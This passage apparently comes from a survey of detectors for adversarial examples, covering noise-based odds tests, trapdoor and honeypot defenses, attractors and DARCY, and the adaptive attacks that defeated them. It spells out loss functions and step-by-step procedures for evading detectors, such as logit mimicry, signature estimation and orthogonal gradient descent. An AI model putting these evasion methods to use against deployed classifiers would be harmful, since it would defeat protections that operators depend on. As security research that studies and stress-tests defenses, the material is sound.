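The system can use the same numbers to correct the label of a flagged input, by outputting the class whose ḡᵢ exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues got better corrections from a logistic regression that uses all the ḡᵢ values, but training it requires adversarial examples.

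In this invented example, the classifier labels two images "dog". For natural dog images, the lead of "dog" over "cat" shrinks by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 3. For the lead over "truck", the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the threshold is 2.5.

| | Natural dog | Altered cat |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog, truck | 2, 9, 1 | 5, 9, 1 |
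| Average logits with noise | 2.5, 8.5, 1.2 | 6.5, 7.5, 1.1 |
| Lead over cat, without and with noise | 7 and 6 | 4 and 1 |
| Lead over truck, without and with noise | 8 and 7.3 | 8 and 6.4 |
| Standardized value for cat | (1 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.4 | (3 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 4.4 |
| Standardized value for truck | (0.7 − 0.7) / 0.4 = 0 | (1.6 − 0.7) / 0.4 = 2.25 |
| Result | accepted as a dog | flagged and relabeled as a cat |

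After the detector adds noise, the classifier still labels the altered cat image "dog", with a score of 7.5 against 6.5 for "cat". But the lead over "cat" has shrunk far more than it does for unaltered images of dogs, so the detector can flag the image as adversarial and identify "cat" as its true class.

### The reported results

Roth and colleagues tested the detector with projected gradient descent, using an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. With their most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector caught 99.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of natural images. With two smaller networks, it caught 95.0% and 93.8%. Across five ImageNet classifiers, it caught between 99.6% and 99.9%, with false positive rates from 0.3% to 1.9%.

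The corrected labels were right for 92.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, while an adversarially trained network of the same design classified 55.2% correctly. Accuracy on natural images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. The main drawback was computing time, because the full version uses several kinds and strengths of noise, runs the classifier on 256 noisy copies for each, and takes a majority vote.

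Roth and colleagues tested their detector with an adaptive attack, using the method Carlini and Wagner had used against dropout. At every step, they averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong answer would survive noise. This lowered the detection rate to 71.4% on the most accurate classifier, at a 4.5% false positive rate. Computing gradients through the test itself worked less well. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it.

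### Why the adaptive attack failed

Tramèr and colleagues found the reason by looking at the two leads separately. To escape detection, an attack must keep the difference between them about as small as it is for a natural image. Standard attacks make one of the leads abnormal. The invented numbers below continue the example, in which the detector flags an image if the lead over "cat" shrinks by 2.3 or more.

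| Image labeled "dog" | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| Projected gradient descent, averaged over noise | 30 | 26 | 4 |

A low-confidence attack stops just past the decision boundary, so noise pushes the image back over it. Projected gradient descent keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, and a very large lead can fall further when noise is added. Averaging the attack's objective over noise makes the wrong answer stable, but still pushes the lead as high as possible. That was enough to bypass the dropout detector, which only checked whether random runs agreed. To bypass the odds test, the attacker needs a lead that is both stable under noise and ordinary in size.

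### Imitating natural logits

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, designed an attack that does this directly. They call it logit mimicry. For each class t, the attacker averages the logits of natural images that the classifier puts in that class, once without noise (h_t) and once with it (h′_t). The attack then minimizes

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖.

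An image that meets both goals has the same logits as an average member of class t, with and without noise, so the odds test measures nothing unusual.

Hosseini and colleagues also built a stronger version of the detector to check that the attack did more than exploit a crude threshold. This version is a small neural network trained to recognize attacks from all the logits, with and without noise. They attacked both versions on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table gives the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. Noise levels are standard deviations, with pixels on a scale from −1 to 1.

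| Detector and noise level | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds test, 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Odds test, 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Odds test, 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained network, 0.1 | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Trained network, 1 | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |

The third row supports Tramèr and colleagues' explanation. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 turns nearly every pixel value into the minimum or maximum at random, so the noisy copies retain almost nothing of the image. The test still caught 98.6% of ordinary attacks. It was probably detecting their excessive confidence rather than any return towards the true class.

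Hosseini and colleagues then trained the detector on mimicry images. It caught 62.7% of new ones, but only 1.7% once the attack included the detector's loss. Next, they alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final version caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images but only 2.9% of those designed to evade it. They conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their experiments show this only for one ordinary classifier and one small detector. Their explanation applies more widely. A classifier can be accurate without responding to noise in any particular way, so an attacker can change that response and still make the classifier give the wrong answer.

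Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar attack independently and needed no averages. As in their attack on generative classifiers, they imitate one natural image xₜ from another class, but this time they match its logits by minimizing

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖².

The attack always fooled the classifier. Although it took no account of noise, the detector caught only 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. More sources made the detector weaker because each one adds a chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be looser. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching loss over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%, below the rate for natural images.

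Logit matching may not work against every classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is hard to give an image the logits of another class when the classifier is adversarially trained. They leave open how well the odds test would perform with such a classifier.

### Attackers who can only send queries

These attacks use the classifier's gradients. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested whether the odds test helps against an attacker who sees only the system's outputs. This attacker trains a substitute classifier on the labels that the system returns for training images, then crafts adversarial examples against the substitute and relies on them to transfer to the system.

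A detector can interfere with the training because the attacker gets no class label for images the detector refuses. In this experiment, the attacker discards those images. Mahmood and colleagues left open whether an attacker could learn something from the refusals instead.

They measured the share of attacks that the system either refused or classified correctly. The table shows their results for a many-step untargeted attack by an attacker who had all the training images.

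| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks handled, no defense | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Attacks handled, odds test | 57.8% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy lost on natural images | 21.4 points | 18.1 points |

The gain was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over attackers who held between 1% and 100% of the training images. The odds test was one of only two defenses, out of nine in the study, that gave more than marginal protection on CIFAR-10.

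Much of this gain may come simply from refusing more inputs. If the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 is due to refusals, the detector refused about 23% of the natural images the classifier got right. Refusing 23% of all inputs at random would have raised the first figure by about 17 points, roughly half the actual gain. On Fashion-MNIST, random refusals at the corresponding rate would have helped more than the detector did.

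The experiment is also a doubtful test of the original design. Mahmood and colleagues wrote their own version, and its accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images was 0.3% at a stated false positive rate of 1% and 99.3% at a stated rate of 80%. Accuracy should fall as false positives rise, so the thresholds or their labels were probably reversed. Roth and colleagues' original version lost almost no accuracy.

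### Resisting noise near a boundary

An attacker can make an image resist noise by pushing it deep into the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to detect such images too. They cite theoretical work suggesting that natural images in high dimensions lie close to a boundary with every other class. Random noise is still unlikely to push a natural image across a boundary, because few directions lead across one, but a gradient attack finds such a direction quickly.

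Their detector therefore runs tests of both kinds:

- The noise test adds Gaussian noise and measures the total change in the class probabilities. It rejects the input if the change is too large.
- The boundary test attacks the input and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label. It does this once with a chosen target class and once with any other class, and rejects the input if either count is too high.

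The tests seem hard for an attacker to pass together. An adversarial image just past the boundary takes few steps to change class, but noise can push it back into the true class. Moving the image deeper into the wrong class makes it resist noise, but it then takes many steps to get out. When Yu and colleagues optimized their attack on ImageNet to resist noise as well, its images began to pass the noise test after about 100 attack steps, but at almost the same point, the number of steps needed to reach another class rose above the range for natural images.

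Their full adaptive attack minimizes a sum of four losses, λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄:

- L₁ is low when the classifier outputs the target class.
- L₂ is the average change in the probabilities under noise.
- L₃ is low if one gradient step towards a random other class is enough to reach it.
- L₄ is low if one step away from the target class is enough to leave it.

The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, high enough that the attack nearly always fooled the classifier. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for one version of the attack, at a 20% false positive rate and an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Distortion is often visible at that limit.

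| Attack's learning rate | Noise test alone | Boundary test alone, chosen class | All tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the boundary test. The lowest combined detection rate was 49%, well above the 20% that random flagging would achieve. Feature squeezing caught almost nothing under a similar attack. When the detector was set to a 10% false positive rate, its lowest detection rate was 26.4% on ImageNet and 18.7% on CIFAR-10. These rates are modest for a detector that rejects so many natural images and takes about five seconds to check each one. Yu and colleagues acknowledged both drawbacks and did not claim that the detector could not be evaded.

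### Passing both tests

Natural images pass both tests, so the two requirements are compatible. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel shifts an image in any single direction by an amount that also has standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and an adversarial image lies 3σ beyond it, noise carries the image back across only about 0.13% of the time. With σ = 0.1, the noise level that the ImageNet classifier could tolerate, this distance is 0.3, while the noise itself has a typical L2 length of about 39 on a 224-by-224 colour image. An image can therefore resist noise even when its distance from the boundary is less than a hundredth of the noise's length. Real boundaries curve, so an attacker may have to move the image farther past the boundary, but does not need to move it deep into the wrong class.

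Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could balance four losses with only one adjustable weight. They also noticed that, in the original tests, attacks that ignored the detector evaded it 8.5% of the time when they used the cross-entropy loss, which is computed from probabilities, and 32% of the time when they used the logit margin. This gap was odd because the two losses usually perform within a few percentage points of each other.

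The gap came from the code, whose version of projected gradient descent used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the classifier is confident, so step length varied enormously. The detector counted steps of this kind, so its count was a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr's team that they left out the sign intentionally, but Tramèr's team thinks the detector would probably have worked better with it.

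Their own attack avoids the combined loss altogether:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, with the sign, to get a high-confidence adversarial image x′.
2. Draw a straight line from the original x to x′. Every point on it has the form αx′ + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1.
3. Test a point on the line. If it resists noise but is too far from the boundary, move closer to the boundary. If it is near enough but fails the noise test, move deeper into the wrong class.
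4. Repeat this as a binary search until a point passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new x′.

An earlier version of the attack tried 1,000 evenly spaced values of α. It sometimes missed a very narrow range that would have worked, and it took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own attack on every point. The binary search solved both problems. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, within the original perturbation limits, and the detector caught none of the images.

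### Thirteen incomplete evaluations

These two attacks come from a study by Tramèr and colleagues of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. By their account, almost no defense papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They wanted to know whether the newer defenses were robust as a result. All thirteen proved substantially weaker than reported, though a few kept some robustness. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defense, and all but one group replied and confirmed the results.

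Earlier attack papers had mostly presented only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues also described their first guesses, failed attempts and reasons for changing approach, because they suspected that designers were copying finished attacks without knowing why they worked. Roth and colleagues' use of the dropout attack fits this pattern.

Five of the thirteen defenses can reject inputs: the two noise detectors, Yin and colleagues' class-by-class detectors, Li and colleagues' generative classifiers, and Yang and colleagues' audio detector. The designers of all five had tried to attack the detector along with the model. Their attacks often failed because the loss could improve through changes that didn't help evade the detector, or because it combined goals that were hard to optimize together. In the first case, more steps and restarts cannot fix the problem, since even the best possible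 loss may not produce a successful attack.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new optimization techniques. They recommend starting with the simplest loss that describes a successful attack and adding to it only when the attack fails, since a simple attack is easier to diagnose. They also warn against using their attacks as a standard test, because someone can always build a weak defense that stops any given attack. AutoAttack, an automated collection of attacks, only partly succeeded against two of the defenses they broke completely. It also can't be run directly on many detectors, so anyone testing one of those has to write an attack for it.

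## Trapdoors that lure attacks into a known pattern

The detectors described so far look for traces that attacks leave by accident. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing the trace in advance. The defender trains a classifier with deliberate weaknesses, called trapdoors, which an attack should find more easily than the natural ones. An attack that follows a trapdoor produces inner-layer values that the defender has already recorded. The idea comes from honeypots, decoy systems that network defenders set up for intruders to break into.

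### Planting and recognizing a trapdoor

The training method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that it gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the defender plants one trigger for each class t. Adding the trigger Δ_t to an image blends a pattern of random noise into a few small squares:

new pixel = (1 − m) · old pixel + m · pattern value,

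where m is usually 0.1 inside the squares and 0 elsewhere. A pixel with a brightness of 100 and a pattern value of 250 becomes 115. To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues used one 6-by-6 square in the corner of the image. To protect every class, they gave each one its own set of five 3-by-3 squares in random places.

For an image x of class y, training minimizes

ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · Σ ℓ(F(x + Δ_t), t), summed over all classes t other than y.

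The first term keeps the classifier F accurate on natural images. The second teaches it to output t whenever an image contains the trigger for t, and λ sets the balance between them. The defender then records a signature for each class:

S_t = the average of g(x + Δ_t) over images x from other classes,

where g(x) is the list of values just before the softmax. If the classifier puts a new input x in class t, the detector computes the cosine similarity

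cos(g(x), S_t) = g(x) · S_t / ( ‖g(x)‖ ‖S_t‖ ),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold φ_t, which the defender sets from the similarities of known natural images to get the desired false positive rate.

Suppose the detector uses three values per image, the signature for "dog" is (6, 1, 8), and the threshold is 0.8. A natural dog image with the values (8, 6, 1) has a similarity of 0.61 to the signature, so the detector accepts it. An altered cat image with the values (5, 2, 9) has a similarity of 0.99, so the detector flags it.

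Adding a trapdoor for every class lowered accuracy on natural images by at most about one percentage point on four datasets, including a face dataset with 1,283 classes. Training took up to 50% longer.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues prove two theorems about trapdoors. Both assume that adding the trigger Δ_t makes the classifier output t with probability at least 1 − μ. In the first theorem, if an attacker's image has nearly the same features as the image with the trigger, the attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. The second allows the attacker's images to come from a different distribution than the defender's. If the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most ρ, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). For μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, that bound is 92%.

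Both theorems therefore mean that an image resembling the trapdoor will fool the classifier. Detection depends on the converse, that an image which fools the classifier will resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments for this. However, their abstract presents the similarity between attacks and trapdoors as proved.

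Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, built a model that shows the gap. It combines three networks:

M(x) = D(x) · W(x) + (1 − D(x)) · C(x).

C is an ordinary classifier, W identifies which class's trigger an image contains, and D gives the probability that the image contains any trigger. If there is a trigger, D is close to 1 and the model gives W's answer. Otherwise, D is close to 0 and the model gives C's answer, so the model achieves both training goals. But D also stays close to 0 for small changes to a natural image, so an attack gets its gradient almost entirely from C and finds C's natural weaknesses. Measurements on 10,000 MNIST images confirmed that C dominates the gradient. Because this model is hand-built, it doesn't show that trained classifiers behave this way, but it does show that the training objective alone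 can't guarantee that attacks follow the trapdoors.

### Results against attacks that ignore the trapdoors

Ordinary attacks on trained classifiers fell into the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues ran six kinds of targeted attack on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and faces. With trapdoors for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of each kind of attack at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 88.3% at a 2% rate.

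They also compared trapdoors with feature squeezing, MagNet and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The table gives each detector's average detection rate over the six attacks and, in brackets, its lowest rate for any one attack. The false positive rate was 5% for every detector except MagNet, which had a rate between 4.7% and 7.9%.

| | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
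| Feature squeezing | 97% (94%) | 80% (45%) | 78% (33%) | 80% (59%) |
| MagNet | 94% (83%) | 95% (89%) | 93% (82%) | 95% (89%) |
| LID | 92% (86%) | 90% (67%) | 90% (79%) | 85% (72%) |
| Trapdoors | 98% (94%) | 97% (96%) | 97% (94%) | 98% (95%) |

The paper prints an average of 90% for feature squeezing on traffic signs, but its six individual results average 80%.

None of these attacks took the detectors into account. The six are also less varied than they look, because two of them, backward pass differentiable approximation and a method that estimates gradients from random shifts, are tools for attacking defenses that hide their gradients. Trapdoors leave the gradients intact, so these tools should add little to ordinary projected gradient descent.

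The trapdoor detector withstood high-confidence attacks, which had defeated earlier detectors. When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence parameter κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate fell below 2% on all four datasets. The trapdoor detector caught between 97% and 100% of attacks at every κ from 0 to 100. The researchers suggest that high-confidence attacks are less likely to stop in a small dip in the loss and more likely to reach the trapdoor's strong shortcut.

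### Static, skilled and oracle attackers

Shan and colleagues distinguish three attackers by what they know about the defense:

- A static attacker doesn't know about the trapdoors and treats the model as undefended.
- A skilled attacker knows that the model has trapdoors and that the detector examines features, but not what the trapdoors look like.
- An oracle attacker knows the shape, position and strength of every trapdoor, and its signature.

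All three attackers have the model's parameters. The basic threat model assumes they don't have access to the training data or the detector. If the detector leaks, the defender can replace it and the trapdoors.

In several of the adaptive tests, the attacker tried to remove the trapdoors. Pruning little-used neurons cut the model's accuracy by more than 32%, and fewer than 5% of the attacks made on the pruned model worked on the original. A substitute model trained on the original's answers to queries also had the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the resulting attacks.

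An oracle attacker can train a copy of the model to forget its trapdoors, then use that copy to craft adversarial images. On traffic signs, the detector flagged only 7.4% of these images, but across the datasets tested, at most 6.7% of such images fooled the model that still had its trapdoors. At most 3% transferred when the attacker instead used the classifier from before the defender added trapdoors. These low transfer rates are hard to interpret because the attacks were targeted, and targeted attacks often transfer poorly between ordinary models too.

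An attacker can evade detection without removing the trapdoors by finding an adversarial image whose features don't resemble the trapdoor signature. Two attacks of this kind in an earlier version of the paper were largely ineffective. One took smaller steps, and the other required a minimum perturbation size.

### Carlini's break

After a security conference accepted the paper by Shan and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense, and they shared their code. Carlini (2020) reports his results on the basic version in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 for this version against existing attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which was allowed perturbations 6.3 times as large.

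The first attack used the simplest loss that covers both goals. It looked for the image x′ within the 8/255 limit that maximizes

L(F(x′), y) − λ · cos(g(x′), S),

where L is the classifier's loss on the true class y and S is the signature. Carlini tried values of λ by hand, found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. With 100 steps of gradient descent, this cut the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The designers had tried the same loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

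Optimizing a weighted sum can still use too much of the perturbation on one goal. The second attack therefore alternated between the goals, lowering the similarity to the trapdoor when the classifier was wrong and raising the classifier's loss when the classifier was right. This cut the detector's AUC to 0.02. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 0% of the attacks, because the adversarial images nearly always resembled the trapdoor less than natural images did.

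Keeping the signature secret doesn't help, because an attacker can estimate it:

1. Run an ordinary attack on many images, ignoring the detector.
2. Average the features g(x′) of the resulting adversarial images.
3. Use this average in place of S, and repeat the attack that evades the detector.

The detector and the estimate both rely on ordinary attacks producing features close to the signature, so an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging those features. If the features aren't close to the signature, the detector misses the attacks anyway. Replacing the trapdoors after a leak doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can estimate the new signatures from the new model.

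Carlini also argues more generally that the detector cannot catch more than half of the attacks if an attacker finds two adversarial versions of an image with features at right angles to each other, and submits one at random. This holds only if each class has a single signature and the similarity threshold is above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between the two versions would have a similarity of about 0.71 to both.

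Carlini broke the defense two and a half hours after first opening the code, and published a screen recording of every keystroke. Such attacks typically took about that long. Carlini thinks researchers learn little from a defense that fails to ordinary gradient descent, except that one idea doesn't work.

### Random neurons and extra trapdoors

Shan and colleagues added the attacks to the final version of their paper, agreed that they broke the basic defense, and tested two changes to it. The first computes the similarity from a random subset of neurons, which the defender can change at any time. An attack that lowers the overall similarity may not lower it for every subset. Earlier experiments had shown that few neurons are enough for a signature. On traffic signs, signatures using about 900 neurons, chosen at random from any layers except the first two, still caught more than 96% of ordinary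 attacks. The second change plants several trapdoors per class, so that an attack has more to avoid.

Shan and colleagues tested both changes, using a random subset of neurons and adding extra trapdoors, on MNIST against two attacks. The oracle signature attack uses the exact signature. Against the basic defense, it fooled the classifier and escaped detection nearly 90% of the time. Using only 5% of the neurons cut this to about 40%, and extra trapdoors made little further difference. The trapdoor vault attack estimates the signature from the attacker's own adversarial images, which it groups into clusters if there are several trapdoors. The two changes together reduced its success to below 40%, partly because the estimates contained errors. Shan and colleagues expect that an attacker could reduce these errors.

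They call these results preliminary. Each figure comes from ten attacks on each of five models, so a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An attacker could also optimize against many random subsets at once, much as Carlini and Wagner did with random networks to defeat dropout. Carlini did not test the amended defense and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

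Bryniarski and colleagues did so a year later, on CIFAR-10. They used the designers' trained model and included the random choice of neurons. Their main attack, orthogonal projected gradient descent, works on one goal at a time and keeps each step from undoing progress on the other. The selective version omits this correction. All attacks were targeted.

| | SR@5, limit 0.01 | SR@50, limit 0.01 | SR@5, limit 0.031 | SR@50, limit 0.031 |
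|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |

The originally reported success rate at the smaller limit was 2%. Against the orthogonal attack, the detector would stop fewer than one attack in ten, even if it were set to reject half of all natural images. The detector was working, since it had an AUC of 0.994 against the fast gradient sign method. Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the model to different software, so they sent their adversarial images to the designers, who confirmed that the images evaded the original detector.

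Even after these attacks, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim that models with trapdoors accurately detect state-of-the-art attacks.

### Attractors

Zhang, Chang and Lee tried to force the gradient towards the trap instead of relying on training to produce this effect. They add the classifier's class scores to those of a watermark decoder, a network that measures how strongly an image contains each class's hidden pattern. An attack that raises the combined score for "dog" therefore tends to strengthen the hidden "dog" pattern too. The detector looks for images unusually close to one of these patterns, which they call attractors. Attractors lie all over the space of images, so there is no single trigger per class for an attacker to recover by averaging.

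The combined model misdirected ordinary attacks as intended. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool attack both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector only 1.9% of the time. But an attacker with the model's parameters can separate the two networks and attack the classifier alone. To prevent this, Zhang, Chang and Lee disguised the combination, which weakened the defense. They then tried attacks that average the gradient over several steps or nearby images to smooth out the attractors' influence. At a 0.5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded up to 24.3% of the time against the plain combination and up to 46.2% against the disguised one.

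Transferred attacks were a larger problem. Fast gradient sign images made on a separate model fooled the disguised model 73% of the time, compared with 76% for an undefended one. An attack that never uses the defended model's gradient can't follow an attractor. Zhang, Chang and Lee reduced the rate to 13% by adding an adversarially trained classifier and rejecting inputs on which the two models disagreed, so most of that protection came from the second classifier.

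### Trapdoor words

Trapdoors are well suited to defending text classifiers against universal triggers, which are short fixed phrases that change a classifier's answer on almost any text. For example, adding "zoning zoombie" to the front of "this movie is awesome" made one classifier label the review negative. Attackers have to search for such phrases, and *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) plants words for them to find. To protect the label "positive", DARCY might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews and train the classifier to call them positive. A small second network learns to recognize the values that such texts produce in the classifier's last layer. It caught up to 99% of ordinary universal triggers, with a false positive rate below 2% in most cases.

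Extra trapdoors helped much more here than they had with images. Le and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that trapdoors exist but has no access to the detector, and who trains a substitute detector on triggers found in ten searches. With one trapdoor per label, this attacker cut the detection rate almost to zero. With ten or more, the detector caught over 98% of attacks, because the searches usually ended at the same few trapdoors and the attacker didn't find the rest. An attacker with access to the real detector still reduced detection sharply, regardless of the number of trapdoors.

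Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, turned that last case into a stronger attack. The attack first records the detector's output on natural texts. As it builds a trigger word by word, it keeps only candidates that produce similar detector output, then chooses the one that lowers the classifier's accuracy the most. They call this a black-box attack, but their algorithm requires access to the detector's outputs. The table gives their results for three-word triggers on film reviews.

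| Classifier | Ordinary triggers caught | New triggers caught | False positive rate, new triggers | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 75.5% and 0.7% |
| Recurrent network | 100% | 36.1% | 19.6% | 77.7% and 24.5% |
| BERT (a pre-trained language model) | 91.7% | 49.8% | 30.5% | 81.1% and 15.5% |

The detector seems to have remained somewhat useful on the last two classifiers, but it also flagged many natural texts, and its AUCs were only 0.58 and 0.60. On another collection of reviews, the detector for BERT flagged every text.

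### Trapdoors for other purposes

Later work uses trapdoors mainly against other threats. *Trap-MID* (2024) plants them to mislead model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training images from a model. As a side effect, the signature test detected over 78% of adversarial examples from AutoAttack, which does not try to avoid the signature. Honeypots are also used against model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes HoneypotNet, which adds a backdoor that becomes active only in the copy, so that the owner can identify the copy. The paper also proposes its own method for diverting the attacker during the copying.

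## Attacks built to fool classifier and detector together

An attack on an undefended classifier has one goal, a wrong answer, and a limit on the size of the perturbation. Projected gradient descent can enforce that limit by clipping pixels after every step. A detector adds a second goal, and no simple operation like clipping can make it accept an image. Many of the attacks in earlier sections therefore add the two losses together and minimize

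L(x′) + λ · g(x′).

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, g is the detector's score, which is negative when it accepts the image, and λ is a weight. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the attack depends on choosing λ well, just as the earlier Carlini-Wagner attack depends on a well-chosen constant. The range of weights that work can be narrow, as Carlini found when attacking the trapdoor detector.

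### Perturbation waste

With a bad weight, the attack can overshoot one goal and miss the other. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack has used part of its limited perturbation on a goal it had already met. The invented run below sets λ = 1 and uses the logit margin as the classifier's loss, so a negative value means the classifier outputs the target class.

| Step | Classifier's margin | Detector's score | Weighted sum |
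|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 60 | −8 | 3 | −5 |

By step 40 the attack has fooled the classifier, but it keeps increasing the target class's lead because this lowers the sum of the classifier and detector losses fastest. The detector flags the result, even though the sum falls throughout and makes the optimization seem to be working.

Suppose the attacker then tries λ = 10, and the run ends with a margin of 3 and a detector score of −4. The detector now accepts the image easily, but the classifier doesn't output the target class. Suppose also that the size limit allows a successful image, which scores −0.5 on both. At each of the two weights tried, this image has a higher weighted sum than the failed image from that run. Its sum is lower than the first failure's only if λ is above 2.1, and lower than the second's only if λ is below 1,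 so no single weight gives it the lowest sum of the three.

Even if a suitable weight exists, the attacker doesn't know it in advance, and it has to work throughout the search. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two goals conflict for one part of their own detector. They computed the cosine between the direction that fools the classifier and the direction that lowers the detector's score. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposite. The median was −0.03 on natural images. On 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, the median was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of them. The goals barely conflicted on natural images, where the search starts, but conflicted strongly once the classifier was fooled, so one weight may not suit the whole search.

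Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet avoided some of this waste by using losses that each stop falling once the attack meets the corresponding goal. The weights on the losses still matter while both goals are unmet.

### Selective and orthogonal descent

Selective gradient descent has no weight. It works on one goal at a time:

1. Check which class the classifier gives the current image.
2. If it isn't t, take a step that lowers the classifier's loss.
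3. If it is t, take a step that lowers the detector's score.
4. Bring the image back inside the size limit, and repeat.

Tramèr and colleagues had alternated in much the same way against Yin and colleagues' detectors. Each step uses only one gradient, so neither loss can dominate because of its scale. But a step towards one goal can still undo progress on the other. Carlini noticed this when he attacked the trapdoor detector, and he removed the part of the classifier step that affects the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues apply this correction to both kinds of step and call the result orthogonal projected gradient descent.

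Let u be the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest, and v the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. In step 2, the orthogonal attack replaces u with

u − (u·v / v·v) v,

and in step 3 it replaces v with v − (u·v / u·u) u. Each new direction is at right angles to the one it must not disturb. These are the standard formulas for a projection. The two papers print different ones: Carlini's gives a right angle only if both gradients have the same length, and Bryniarski and colleagues' has the two vectors the wrong way round.

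Suppose an image has two pixels, with u = (3, 1) and v = (−2, 1). Then u·v = −5 and v·v = 5, so the orthogonal step for the classifier is u + v = (1, 2). A small step's progress toward a goal is proportional to the step's dot product with that goal's direction.

| Step | Progress on classifier | Progress on detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step for the classifier, (3, 1) | 10 | −5 |
| Plain step for the detector, (−2, 1) | −5 | 5 |
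| Orthogonal step for the classifier, (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Orthogonal step for the detector, (−0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.5 |

One plain step of each kind gives a total progress of 5 on the classifier and 0 on the detector. One orthogonal step of each kind gives 5 on the classifier and 2.5 on the detector. The cosine between u and v here is −0.71, close to the median that Yun and colleagues measured.

The correction holds only for small steps, since both gradients change as the image changes. Attacks with an L-infinity limit often use only the sign of each component of the step, which would turn (1, 2) into (1, 1) and lose some progress on the detector. If u and v are exactly opposite, the orthogonal step is zero. Carlini considers the plain and orthogonal versions equivalent given enough steps, so the benefit is mainly speed.

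Bryniarski and colleagues ran the orthogonal attack on the trapdoor detector and on three others that nobody had yet broken. They ran the selective attack on three of these four detectors.

### Dense Layer Analysis

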